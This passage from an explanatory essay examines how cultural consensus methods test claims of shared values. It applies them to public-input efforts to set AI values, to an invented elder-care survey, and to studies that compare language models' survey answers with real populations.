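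| Same competence for everyone | 23% | 10 |

Removing the stretch from the full model reduced the number of consensuses from six (seven in the paper's main table) to one but made the predictions only slightly worse. The data therefore fit the claim that these raters had one view of leadership almost as well as they fit the claim that the raters had six.

### Four American views of AI

In *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI Through the Lens of Cultural Consensus Theory* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2024), the same researchers applied a version without embeddings to a survey of American opinion. The polling company Morning Consult had surveyed 2,105 adults online in September 2021 and weighted the sample to match the population. The 62 items covered concern about various consequences of AI, the likelihood of its benefits, which uses were responsible, how well regulated it was, whom people trusted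 to set standards for it, and how far it had contributed to problems such as political polarisation. Respondents answered on a four-point scale, which Gürkan and Suchow coded from most negative to most positive.

The model found four consensuses, with 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 members. The largest group therefore had 58% of the respondents, although the paper says 55.3%. The groups' consensus positions on the most divisive item in five of the six sections, from 0 for most negative to 1 for most positive, were:

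| Item | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less personal interaction | .30 | .77 | .01 | .89 |
| Smarter technology | .11 | .55 | .03 | .93 |
| Automating manufacturing jobs | .18 | .75 | .02 | .94 |
| Trust in colleges and universities | .35 | .82 | .02 | .97 |
| Threats to democracy | .50 | .67 | .04 | .96 |

The groups differed most over automating manufacturing jobs. The paper gives an average position of .52 on that item, which does not match the position of any group. They agreed more about the lack of transparency in how AI systems make decisions, which strongly concerned every group except the fourth.

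Groups 3 and 4 are the hardest to interpret. Their positions on these items are almost at the ends of the scale, and Gürkan and Suchow describe one as consistently more negative than the other groups and one as consistently more positive. These people may have had very firm opinions, or they may have chosen an extreme answer every time to finish the survey quickly. The model's corrections for shift and stretch can't settle this, because someone whose answers are all at one end of the scale shows almost no variation to correct. The researchers could have checked how many members of each group gave the same answer to nearly every item.

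The questions also asked mainly for people's own opinions, so the result is close to the latent structure analysis that Batchelder and Romney recommended for such questions. A "consensus" here therefore means a cluster of people with similar attitudes. The survey took place more than a year before ChatGPT's release, so it is weak evidence about American opinion now.

### Telling a subculture from noise

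Sorting people by their answers always produces groups whose members agree with one another, even if everyone answered at random. A researcher who divides the town by what people said about care homes will find that each half agrees about care homes. To test whether the camps are real, she needs answers she didn't use for the sorting. For example, she can form the groups from a random half of the questions, check whether they also differ on the other half, and repeat this with many random splits of the questions. Real camps should keep differing on the other half, provided they disagree about more than one or two things.

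New questions don't rule out the effect of answering habits, though. Someone who always picks the ends of the scale will do so on new questions too, which may explain some of the improvement that Gürkan and Suchow found when they allowed several consensuses. The researcher should check whether two groups rank the duties differently or only use different parts of the scale. She can also simulate a town with one consensus and realistic competences and answering habits, then fit the model to it. If the model usually finds four groups in the simulated town, finding four in the real town is very weak evidence that it has more than one consensus.

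Information from outside the questionnaire can help show whether the groups are real. The senators' parties and the Bangladeshi attendants' training made the groups found among them believable. The groups in the leadership ratings and the AI survey, however, didn't closely match respondents' demographics. Gürkan and Suchow took this to show that demographics can't capture the complexity of people's views. That may be right, but groups that were mostly noise would also fail to match demographics.

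No statistical rule fully settles when to stop splitting a group. Gürkan and Suchow also describe a faster method, which starts with everyone in one group and finds the person whose answers correlate least with the group's consensus. If the correlation is below a cut-off, that person's answers become the starting point for a new group. The method then reassigns everyone and repeats these steps until nobody falls below the cut-off. The researcher chooses the cut-off, and so largely chooses the number of groups. With a short questionnaire and a high cut-off, the method will create new groups for people who merely guessed badly.

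The BIC avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but the number of consensuses it selects depends on how many people took part. Suppose that two equal camps, each with a competence of .7, answer 30 questions. By a rough calculation, with 200 respondents the BIC would detect both camps once the camps disagreed about roughly four questions. With 40 respondents, they would have to disagree about seven or eight. A small study may therefore find one consensus where a large study of the same population finds two.

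A researcher can reasonably stop when another split no longer improves predictions on fresh questions, or when it creates groups too small to give reliable answers. With an average competence of .5, the combined ratings of five people have an expected correlation of only about .79 with their group's true consensus. She should also check which answers a split changes. Dividing the town into three groups instead of two may improve the fit only because one group is more emphatic than another about the same duties. If the groups' answers about the daughter's job are unchanged, the extra split doesn't matter for that question.

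The models with several consensuses discussed here also put each person in exactly one group. Gürkan and Suchow acknowledge that this may not match how people live. A woman might agree with the older townspeople about money and with the younger ones about care homes. If many people do this, the researcher may get a clearer picture by treating money and care as separate cultural domains and looking for a consensus in each.

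## Checking a claim of shared values before tuning an AI system

A researcher who wrongly reports one consensus can publish a correction. If a developer tunes an AI system to a value that a population supposedly shares, the system will act on the mistake in every conversation where the value matters. (Tuning is the further training that shapes how a language model behaves once it can already produce fluent text.)

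According to LawAI, a legal think tank, only Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) publish stand-alone documents that specify values for training. Both have asked members of the public what such documents should say, but they required different evidence of agreement.

### What developers have counted as agreement

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues report that 1,002 adults proposed statements about how an AI should behave and voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The sample matched the adult population on age, gender, income and geography. Moderators cut the 1,127 submitted statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant proposals.

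The participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives the average as 34 per person, which is actually the number per submitted statement.) If the voting platform, Polis, had chosen statements at random from the final 275, two people would have voted on only about five of the same ones. That is far too few to measure how far any pair agreed. Polis instead placed people on a two-dimensional map of opinion and divided the map into clusters, which produced two opinion groups. The organisers then scored each statement by its group-aware consensus:

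GAC = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

A statement supported by 85% of each group scores .72, while one supported by 95% of one group and 60% of the other scores .57. The organisers kept only statements that scored at least about .723, so each statement they kept had at least 72% support in both groups. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company's own account of the project, gives two examples of statements that failed because the groups disagreed. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare.

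This was a much stricter test of agreement than a simple majority. But the organisers chose the cut-off to match the 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, taking the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, rather than by deciding how much agreement is enough. If Americans had agreed far less, the same procedure would still have produced 95 ideas, with a lower cut-off. The score also depends on the number of groups, since a statement with 85% support in each of four groups would score only .52. In this case agreement was high, with a median score of .70, equivalent to about 84% support in each group.

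Huang and colleagues acknowledge that no "true" reference point for the threshold existed. They also acknowledge that participants judged each principle separately, which left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. People can all want a chatbot to be truthful and kind but disagree about what it should tell someone whose novel is bad. Training on the agreed principles also didn't make the model's opinions more like the public's. Its answers to survey questions were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum than those of a model trained on Anthropic's constitution, probably because it declined to answer more often.

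The organisers also excluded people who had not recently read about or discussed generative AI, because such people had submitted off-topic statements in pilots. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) nevertheless describes the public constitution as drawn from "a representative U.S. public" and evaluates models against it. It therefore assumes that the agreement found in 2023 still holds and extends to Americans whom the organisers screened out.

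OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who each ranked four possible responses to a series of prompts on sensitive subjects. OpenAI had a model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave, and found that people agreed with the model about 80% of the time.

The 80% measures agreement between people and a document, as interpreted by a model. It is much weaker evidence that the people agreed with one another. If it refers to choices between two responses, two people who each match the model on 80% of them could agree with each other on as few as 60%, because they may differ from the model on different choices. OpenAI focused on preferences it considered shared across the crowd and left the disagreements to future research. It also didn't ask the participants whether its proposed changes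 to the Spec reflected what they had meant.

OpenAI researchers have since released *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of the criteria these participants thought should be used to judge a model's response to each prompt. One version keeps about 15 criteria per prompt, including conflicting ones. The other usually keeps four that are highly rated and supposedly compatible, but the researchers warn that it often reflects the dominant perspectives among the participants.

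The shorter version can make people look more united than they were. In one prompt, a parent wanted help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The four criteria for responses include avoiding personal opinions and affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. It is hard for a response to do both, and the parent may not have wanted either. When people compared new responses, the criteria scores agreed with slightly more than 60% of individual comparisons, but with about 75% of comparisons in the crowd's average ranking. As with national averages of values, the crowd's average is easier to predict than any one person's preferences.

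In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied disagreement by surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday requests. For most requests, two responses leaned towards opposite ends of a value dimension, such as tradition versus secular reasoning, and a third was balanced. In all five countries, people's preferences centred on the balanced responses but spread widely in every direction. The English responses of 21 language models fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side, a range that covered only 41% of people's preference scores.

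Some of that spread must be due to chance. About 14 of each person's 20 requests concerned the two main dimensions, or seven per dimension if split evenly. If someone chose at random among the three hand-written responses, their average score on a dimension would have a standard deviation of about .15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The survey is still good evidence against assuming that a country has one set of preferences, but it may exaggerate how many people hold firm views at the extremes.

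Developers usually collect preferences by having people choose among responses that a model has generated. Zhang and colleagues also found that when one model produced four responses in the ordinary way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model for four responses that represented diverse values raised this to 60%. If nobody is offered a traditional response, people who would have preferred one appear to agree with everyone else. Zhang and colleagues used the more varied method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. Many of its sets of responses have judgments from at least ten people each, so other researchers can check whether people agree.

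Other developers have inferred shared values directly from high rates of agreement. The team behind a Swiss language model wrote a charter of principles for controversial topics and surveyed Swiss residents about it before using it in training. *Apertus* (2025), the model's technical report, says that agreement with every principle was high and concludes that the charter captures "shared Swiss values". Such percentages support the claim that most Swiss residents accept the principles, but they can't show that the principles are distinctively Swiss, because people elsewhere might accept them just as readily.

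"Consensus" can also mean only that large groups have similar averages. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI and reported "broad consensus across topics", largely because the political parties gave similar answers. For instance, 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans worried about job losses. The parties do resemble each other here, but about a third of each wasn't worried. These figures show that party hardly predicts who worries, not that Americans agree. The four groups that Gürkan and Suchow found in an earlier survey about AI didn't closely match demographics either, so comparing parties would probably have missed them. (Anthropic's survey concerned attitudes to AI and how to govern it, and the company did not present it as a source of values for training.)

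### An invented case: who should look after the old

This example and its figures are invented. A developer wants to tune an assistant for a region where, according to a local adviser, people consider elder care a family duty. Before accepting this claim, the developer hires a research team to ask 400 randomly chosen adults 24 yes-or-no questions about ageing parents. Everyone answers each question twice, once with their own view and once with what they think their community's view is. Half of the region's adults are over 45, as are 200 of the people in the sample.

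One of the 24 questions is whether families have a duty to look after their own elderly members. Before collecting any answers, the team writes down three versions of the adviser's claim and a rule for judging each:

| Version of the claim | Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority view: most people here hold it | The 95% interval for own-view agreement lies entirely above 50% | 67% agree (62 to 72) | Supported |
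| One consensus: people here have a single answer to this question | The own-view answers reach an eigenvalue ratio of 3 to 1, and at least 70% of each age group gives the same answer to this question | The ratio is 3.4 to 1, but 88% of older and 46% of younger people agree | Not supported |
| Recognised norm: people here know it as the local view | At least 80% of each age group says that people here hold it | 90% of older and 90% of younger people say so | Supported |

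These rules cover only part of what "shared" can mean. The team hasn't tested whether people give the duty the same priority or whether the region's institutions support it.

A team that looked only at the whole questionnaire would have reported one consensus, because a ratio of 3.4 to 1 passes the customary test. But a ratio for the whole list can't establish that the group shares any one answer. The formal model can't establish this either, since it would give overwhelming odds in favour of yes despite the split.

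The age groups differ by 42 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 34 to 50, so chance can't explain the gap. The older people largely agree, but the younger people are split rather than agreed on the opposite answer. The interval for their 46% runs from 39 to 53, so the team can't tell which answer most younger people in the region would give. Their answers may depend on something other than age, such as whether they have already nursed a parent, which the team could examine with the usual tests for subgroups.

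The community-view answers don't reveal a mistake like the Riyadh men's. Most people in this region do consider elder care a family duty, so the 90% who say so are right, but they may be wrong about how many people hold that view. A 30-year-old woman could answer yes because she thinks nearly all her friends accept the duty, when about half don't. To find out, the team would need to ask people to estimate the percentage who accept it, preferably in their own age group.

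### What each verdict would justify

The majority view would justify a default, meaning what the assistant does when the user hasn't said or implied what they want. Suppose a man writes that his mother can no longer live alone and asks for help making a plan. The assistant could first discuss which relatives might take her in or help care for her, and then mention paid carers and care homes. If he says the family has decided on a care home, the assistant should help him choose one without questioning the decision.

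Even this modest default depends on who uses the assistant. The 67% figure is for the region's adults, and users may be younger. If four in five users were under 45, only about 54% of them would accept the duty (.8 × 46% + .2 × 88%), and if nine in ten were, about half would. The developer could adjust for this, but users may not be the right people to count. The elderly parents may never open the app, yet its advice could affect where they live. The developer therefore has to decide, separately from the survey, whose agreement matters.

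The failure to find one consensus matters most when someone asks the assistant for a judgement. If a woman asks whether it would be wrong to put her father in a care home, the assistant should present both views and the reasons people give for them. It shouldn't tell her that people in her region consider it wrong, because many people there, especially those her age, reject the duty. If at least 70% of each age group had accepted the duty, the assistant could have described this as the region's shared view, although a shared view could still be wrong in her father's case.

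Evidence that people recognise the norm would justify having the assistant describe it. A nurse who has just moved to the region might ask whether her patients' children will expect to care for them at home. The assistant could reply that people there widely regard this as the family's duty, although younger people's own views are divided. That would help her talk to families without the assistant endorsing the norm. If the assistant left out the division among younger people, the norm would sound more secure than it is.

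One system can follow all three verdicts because they apply to different requests. The developer would make a mistake by training the assistant on a single sentence, such as "In this region, elder care is a family duty". The assistant might then use that sentence as a starting point for planning, as a judgment on the woman's choice and as a fact about everyone the nurse will meet, but the survey supports only the first use.

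### Fixing the rules before seeing the answers

The same survey could support very different conclusions. The developer could cite the 90% from the community-view question to claim overwhelming agreement, the eigenvalue ratio to claim a consensus, or the 67% to claim a two-thirds majority. Someone who wanted the opposite result could report that most younger people don't accept the duty. All these figures are accurate, so checking them wouldn't reveal that someone had chosen among them after seeing the results.

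The choice of scoring rule can greatly change how much consensus a researcher finds, even when the answers are much simpler than values. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) examines records of people who discussed a logic puzzle in small groups. Under one way of scoring their final answers, 24% of the groups reached full consensus, but 57% did when only active members were counted.

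Developers also have reasons to prefer one result. A company that has already promised a regional version of its assistant will want to find local values, while one that would rather maintain a single worldwide version will want to find none. This can affect the outcome even when everyone is honest, because a team will look for problems with its rule after an inconvenient result but probably won't after the result it hoped for.

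The team should also decide in advance which groups to compare, because it can always find disagreement by dividing people in enough ways. Ten ways of dividing the sample and 24 questions make 240 comparisons. Even if the groups didn't differ, about 12 of these would be statistically significant at the 5% level. The team can look for unexpected divisions afterwards, but it should test any it finds on new respondents before changing the assistant.

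The team chose its requirement for one consensus, 70% of each age group, by deciding how much dissent it was willing to overlook. No theory establishes 70% as the right number, and another team could reasonably choose 60% or 80%. Fixing the requirement beforehand prevents the team from fitting it to the answers, though it doesn't make the number correct. The team can then report the verdicts under other rules. In this case, any requirement above 46% would have led to the same verdict on one consensus. The majority verdict depends more on the rule, because the team couldn't have confirmed a two-thirds majority with an interval from 62% to 72%.

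The team and the developer should also agree before the survey on how each possible result will affect the assistant. If the assistant would treat elder care as a family duty whatever the survey found, the survey would only make the decision look democratic.

### From agreement to adoption

None of these verdicts shows that an AI system should adopt the value. A century ago, a survey of white residents in many American towns would probably have found strong support for racial segregation, but that wouldn't have made segregation just. Less extreme cases, such as elder care, have the same gap between what people agree on and what is right. People over 45 will need care sooner, and 88% of them accept the duty, but much of the work would fall on younger people, who are divided about it. A majority made up largely of people who would benefit from a duty is weaker support for it than a majority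 that includes most of the people who would have to carry it out.

People can also hold a value without wanting an AI system to promote it. A man may believe that his children owe him care and still object to a chatbot telling them so. The own-view and community-view questions don't cover this, so the team would also need to ask how the assistant should behave. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) reports a survey that made a similar distinction. Participants chose which of two sets of principles they would prefer personally, and which they would prefer for governing how AI behaves towards the American population. The 2023 project asked people directly about an AI's conduct, so in this respect its answers were better suited to tuning than answers about personal values would have been.

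*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the process behind the public constitution involves a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants choose would govern. A third of the people in the invented region don't accept the duty, but they would get the same default as everyone else. The assistant could even help sustain the norm. If it told thousands of young people that everyone around them accepted the duty, those with doubts might become less willing to voice them, and the next community-view survey would show the norm to be as strong as ever.

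After reviewing its own survey, OpenAI rejected some of the changes that participants' answers favoured, partly on principle and partly because they were impractical. One of its concerns was that people judging a single response have no reason to consider what would happen if a system gave similar responses to millions of users, for example in targeted political persuasion.

The best reply to these objections is that somebody has to choose how the system behaves. If the developer ignores what people in the region agree on, it will use its own values, which have no better claim to be right and which far fewer people chose. Presenting both views isn't neutral either, because someone must decide which questions have two respectable sides. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that the task is to find principles that people widely regard as fair, through a process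 that gives no party an arbitrary advantage, rather than to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. People who lose a vote may still accept the result of such a process.

This is a strong argument for preferring a value with wide support to one that a few employees hold, at least for defaults that users can easily change. It makes the 67% a good reason to begin the man's plan with his relatives. But the argument depends on the process being fair, and a high level of agreement doesn't show that it was. In 2023, every participant could vote, but Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project chose the moderation rules, the cut-off and the final wording. OpenAI decided which of the public's preferences to act on. The invented survey gave people no say in what the assistant would do with their answers.

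Under Gabriel's standard, the region's people don't need to agree about elder care if they can agree on how an assistant should handle a subject that divides them. Older and younger people might both want it to ask what a family has already decided before it offers advice. The team could ask the same 400 people whether they want this and apply the same rule, that at least 70% of each age group must be in favour.

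## Comparing a language model with a population's consensus

After tuning the assistant for the invented region, the developer would want to know whether it represents the people there. Suppose the research team asks the model to answer the elder-care questions as each of the 400 adults in the survey would, and it accepts the family duty every time. Its answers would match the region's majority and be correct for 67% of the individuals. But they would include no dissent, although about half of the younger people don't accept the duty. The team therefore has to check both whether the model's answers match the group's and whether they vary as much.

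### What national percentages leave out

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave one of Anthropic's chat models 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about their beliefs and values. For each question, they compared the probability the model gave each option with the percentage of people in a country who chose it. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

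This comparison can reveal that a model puts too much probability on one answer. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose "a strong economy", but the model gave that answer a probability of 1.35%. Telling the model to answer as a Russian could replace one distortion with another. When it was told to do so and asked about sex between unmarried adults, it chose "morally unacceptable" 74% of the time and "morally acceptable" 0.5% of the time. Among real Russians, about 31% chose "morally unacceptable" and 42% chose "morally acceptable".

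Durmus and colleagues acknowledged that averaging people's answers within a country hides a great deal of variation, and that it was "unclear what to do when people within a country have dissenting opinions". Their percentages show how divided a country is on each question, but consensus analysis can also show whether the same people keep dissenting across questions, which the percentages cannot.

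### Sixty sets of model answers for each country

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, used consensus analysis to compare language models with World Values Survey respondents. They selected 146 questions in 12 domains and compared answers for ten countries. They called five countries with little ethnic diversity "single-culture" (Japan, Armenia, the Netherlands, Greece and Germany) and the other five "multi-culture" (the United States, Mexico, Malaysia, Colombia and Peru). Ten models each answered as someone from each country, using six differently worded prompts. The analysis treated the resulting 60 sets of answers per country as 60 informants.

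Pothugunta and Lalor first analysed the models and the human respondents together. In some domains, the models had higher competence scores than the people. They warn that a higher score doesn't mean better knowledge of the culture. A respondent who always gives the typical answer will match the consensus more closely than most people do.

They then analysed the models and the people separately and compared the results in two ways:

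- Match score. This is the share of questions on which the models' consensus answer and the people's consensus answer round to the same point on the scale.
- Difference in variance explained. This is the share of variation that the first factor explains among the models, minus the share it explains among the people. A positive figure means that the models agree with one another more than the people do.

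| Domain | Country group | Match score | Difference in variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Single-culture | .88 | +.121 |
| Corruption | Multi-culture | .80 | +.228 |
| Well-being | Single-culture | .36 | −.305 |
| Well-being | Multi-culture | .44 | −.031 |
| Science and technology | Single-culture | .48 | +.150 |
| Science and technology | Multi-culture | .36 | +.202 |

Pothugunta and Lalor see three kinds of result in these figures. On corruption, the models exaggerated a real consensus, since they mostly gave the people's answers but agreed on them more closely than the people did. On well-being in the single-culture countries, the people had a consensus but the models did not. On science and technology, the models agreed with one another on answers that mostly differed from the people's.

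They also tested whether the two groups of countries differed. After correcting for the 12 domains tested, separately for each measure, they found no significant differences in match scores and a significant difference in variance explained only for well-being (adjusted p = .036). Correcting for all 24 comparisons together would raise that p-value to about .07, so even this difference is doubtful.

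### Questions about hardship

The well-being result is about hardship rather than values. The five questions asked how often in the past year the respondent's family had gone without enough food, medicine, a cash income or safe shelter, or had felt unsafe from crime at home. Most people in Germany or Japan presumably answered "never" to nearly all of them, so their agreement probably reflects fairly comfortable lives rather than a standard they had learned from one another. The five questions also cover only part of the topic, since *ACE-Align* (2026) counts 11 questions on happiness and well-being in the survey.

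A correlation also can't be calculated for someone who gives the same answer to every question, and the paper doesn't explain how these people's answers were handled. Income may also explain the contrast between the country groups, since one includes Japan, Germany and the Netherlands and the other includes Mexico, Colombia and Peru.

The corruption questions were about how many officials, business executives or journalists are corrupt, so they also measured beliefs about the world. The science questions were closer to values. One was about whether people depend too much on science and not enough on faith.

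### What five questions can show

The paper lists five questions each for corruption and for science and technology as well, far short of the twenty that Weller's guide recommends. With so few, the first factor has to look fairly large. Correlating two people's answers involves subtracting each person's average, after which that person's five figures must add up to zero. Anyone who knows four of them can work out the fifth, so the answers can vary in only four independent ways, and the analysis can find at most four factors. Together these explain all the variation, so the largest must explain at least

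100% / 4 = 25%

even if everyone answered at random. With 20 questions, the minimum would be 1/19, or about 5%.

The minimum is the same for people and models, so it can't create a difference between them, but the numbers of respondents can. By a rough calculation, random answers to five questions would produce a first factor of about 27% with 1,000 people and about 32% with 60. If each model gave the same answers whatever the prompt, the models' 60 sets of answers would be ten sets repeated six times, and random answers would produce a first factor of about 43%. The models could therefore seem to agree more than the people by .05 to .16 even if nobody in either group shared anything. This bias shrinks when people do agree. Still, the +.121 for corruption in the single-culture countries is small enough to be mostly bias, while the +.228 in the multi-culture countries is too large for that.

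Consensus analysis requires the 60 sets of answers to be independent, and they aren't. Using six prompts with one model is more like asking the same person six times than asking six people. Five of the ten models also belong to one family, Qwen, and models from different companies learn from much of the same text. The models may agree about Japan because they share training data, even if that data describes Japan poorly.

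### How opposed camps can look like a consensus

Pothugunta and Lalor took the absolute value of each loading before calculating competence, which removes the minus signs that normally indicate disagreement. Suppose 60 people rate five statements from 1 to 4. Forty of them answer 1, 1, 4, 4, 4 and the other twenty answer 4, 4, 1, 1, 1. Every correlation between two people is either 1 or −1, so a single factor explains all of the variation. With the minus signs removed, all 60 people have the same competence, so the consensus answers are simple averages (2, 2, 3, 3, 3), which match nobody's answers.

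As with the US Senate votes, the split would show only in the signs of the loadings. There is no evidence that any of the ten countries was divided this way, but the paper's measures wouldn't have detected such a split.

The match score has a different weakness, because it compares rounded answers. Consensus answers of 7.4 and 7.6 don't match, because they round to 7 and 8, but 6.6 and 7.4 match because both round to 7. The science questions used a ten-point scale, so many of the mismatches behind the scores of .36 and .48 may be near misses, and those scores don't establish that the models agreed on the wrong answers. The corruption questions used a four-point scale, on which averages seldom round to 1 or 4. If two unrelated sets of averages always rounded to 2 or 3, they would match on about half of the questions by chance.

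Survey respondents gave their own answers, but in most of the prompts Pothugunta and Lalor asked the models how "someone" from the country would answer, and in one they asked for a "culturally appropriate" answer. They also set the models' temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero. A forecaster who knew that 60% of Peruvians choose 3 would answer 3 every time, so sixty identical answers don't show that the models represent Peruvians as unanimous.

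The corruption result is the most secure. In the multi-culture countries, the models' consensus answers mostly matched the people's, and the models' answers were probably more alike than the people's were. This is useful evidence that the models made a population look too uniform, but it concerns a question of fact. The study gives little reason to think that the models misrepresented anyone's values. All ten models are older than those now in use, and the only proprietary one was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

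### Answers that change with the wording

A model's survey answers may also be too unstable to represent any population. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell gave five models 180 of the questions that Durmus and colleagues had collected. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than .114, the standard deviation between countries.

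Leaving out a neutral option can make a model appear to hold a value. When GPT-4o had to choose between saving lives in different countries, it seemed to value some nationalities above others. When Khan and colleagues added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

They also prompted the models to adopt particular countries' views. Even with the better of two prompts, the models' answers were 1.94 times as far from people's answers as the countries were from one another. Some of this gap may come from the method, however, because national averages tend to lie near the middle of a scale, while a model has to choose one step. An individual German might also be further from the German average than the French average is.

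Newer models' answers still depend on how researchers ask. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. Telling GPT-5.4 to answer as a person from a given country brought its answers closer to that country's by .031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking it to predict how such a person would answer brought them closer by .073. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, both figures were .019. Pothugunta and Lalor's six prompts included both kinds of request, so some of the variation among their 60 sets of answers may reflect the difference between role-play and prediction.

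### How much people and models vary within a country

Several studies from 2026 measure variation within countries more directly. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models short descriptions of real survey respondents in 12 countries, including their age, religion and general outlook. The models predicted each person's answers to six questions from the World Values Survey. Ziaei then calculated

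spread retained = standard deviation of the predicted answers / standard deviation of the real answers

A figure of 1 means that the predictions vary as much as the people do. GPT-5.4-mini retained .65 of the spread and GPT-4o .58.

Tuning seems to remove much of the variation in a model's answers. A version of Llama 3.1 that had not been tuned to follow instructions had a figure of 1.22, so its answers varied too much. After the first stage of tuning, the figure fell to .59, and the predictions were only 0.9 percentage points more accurate. The untuned model's figures were about the same for rich Western countries (1.21) and for the others (1.22), but after tuning they were .81 and .43.

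Ziaei also trained a tuned model further on survey answers. It became the most accurate predictor in the study, at 58%, but always giving each question's most common answer would have scored 53%. It also retained only .50 of the spread in answers overall and .11 for Nigeria. On whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, both this model and GPT-4o predicted "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents. Kenyans averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). A charity that relied on the model to plan a campaign against domestic violence would wrongly conclude that no one in Kenya thought wife-beating was ever justified.

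Some loss of spread is unavoidable when a model gives its best guess about each person, because people with the same description still differ. Ziaei estimates that an ideal guesser would retain about .31, so the .65 for GPT-5.4-mini isn't by itself evidence that the model misrepresents people. The survey-trained model's results for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, however, were all below .31, so it was ignoring differences that the descriptions would have let it predict. Raising its temperature to 1 hardly changed the overall figure. Asking GPT-4o for the distribution of answers and then sampling from it restored the spread on the wife-beating question, but accuracy fell by 12 percentage points. The study used only six questions and English prompts, so the exact percentages may not hold for other topics.

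Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, also found that models, including GPT-5.4, gave answers with too little variation. They described each simulated person with a real respondent's answers to other value questions. This improved the national averages and added some variation, but the simulated answers still varied much less than real people's. They then widened the predicted distributions without changing the averages, using real answers to other questions to estimate how much to widen them. This brought the total amount of disagreement much closer to the human level. Widening adds no information about who disagrees with whom, though, so it couldn't reveal two camps that the model had missed.

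Too little variation within simulated countries can exaggerate the differences between them. If every simulated Kenyan chooses one answer and every simulated German another, the two countries seem to have nothing in common. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) told models only which country a respondent lived in, and the simulated countries differed from one another by 184% to 501% of the real amount, perhaps partly for this reason. When they instead used detailed profiles that weren't matched to the country, the figure was 14% to 59%. This second method usually did better on the ordinary measures of fit, which compare each simulated country only with its own real population.

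Comparing only national averages can give the opposite impression. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports that four models' estimates varied across societies only 47% to 54% as much as the survey averages did.

### A better test for the elder-care region

The team in the invented region could design a fairer comparison with the answers it already has. It should first measure how well one group of real people matches another. To do this, it could repeatedly draw two random groups of 60 from the 400 respondents, analyse one as if it were the model, and calculate the match score and the difference in variance explained. If the two groups matched on only 80% of the questions, the team shouldn't expect a model to match on more.

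It also needs a comparison that doesn't involve a model. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested two small models on 42 questions in 30 European countries. Averaging the real answers from neighbouring countries estimated a country's averages more accurately than either model did with any prompt. The elder-care team could use surveys from neighbouring regions in the same way. If a model is no more accurate than those surveys, it adds little to what the team could have guessed.

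The team should test one model at a time, with one simulated respondent for each real one. It can vary the prompts and the order of the options to see whether the results change, but it shouldn't count these variations as extra respondents. The 24 elder-care questions are enough for a basic analysis. The team should keep the model's predictions of people's own views separate from its predictions of what they think the community believes. It can then compare the simulated and real respondents on the percentage who gave each answer, the signs of the loadings, and agreement within and between age groups. Researchers could use the Community Alignment dataset to also test preferences about an assistant's responses.

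A model can predict the right amount of variation in a population and still miss how groups differ. Suppose 88% of older people and 46% of younger people accept the family duty, but the model predicts 67% for both groups. Its overall percentage is right, and so is its spread, because the spread of answers to a yes-or-no question depends only on that percentage. But the model has missed the division between old and young, which matters most for the assistant's advice.

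Wang's results suggest that small models would probably fail this part of the test. Adding the name of the country to a respondent's age and sex raised the typical correlation between predicted and real national averages from −.03 to .52, but the predictions of individuals' answers remained almost useless. Larger models might do better. If the assistant's model fails, the developer can still give it the survey's figures for each age group.
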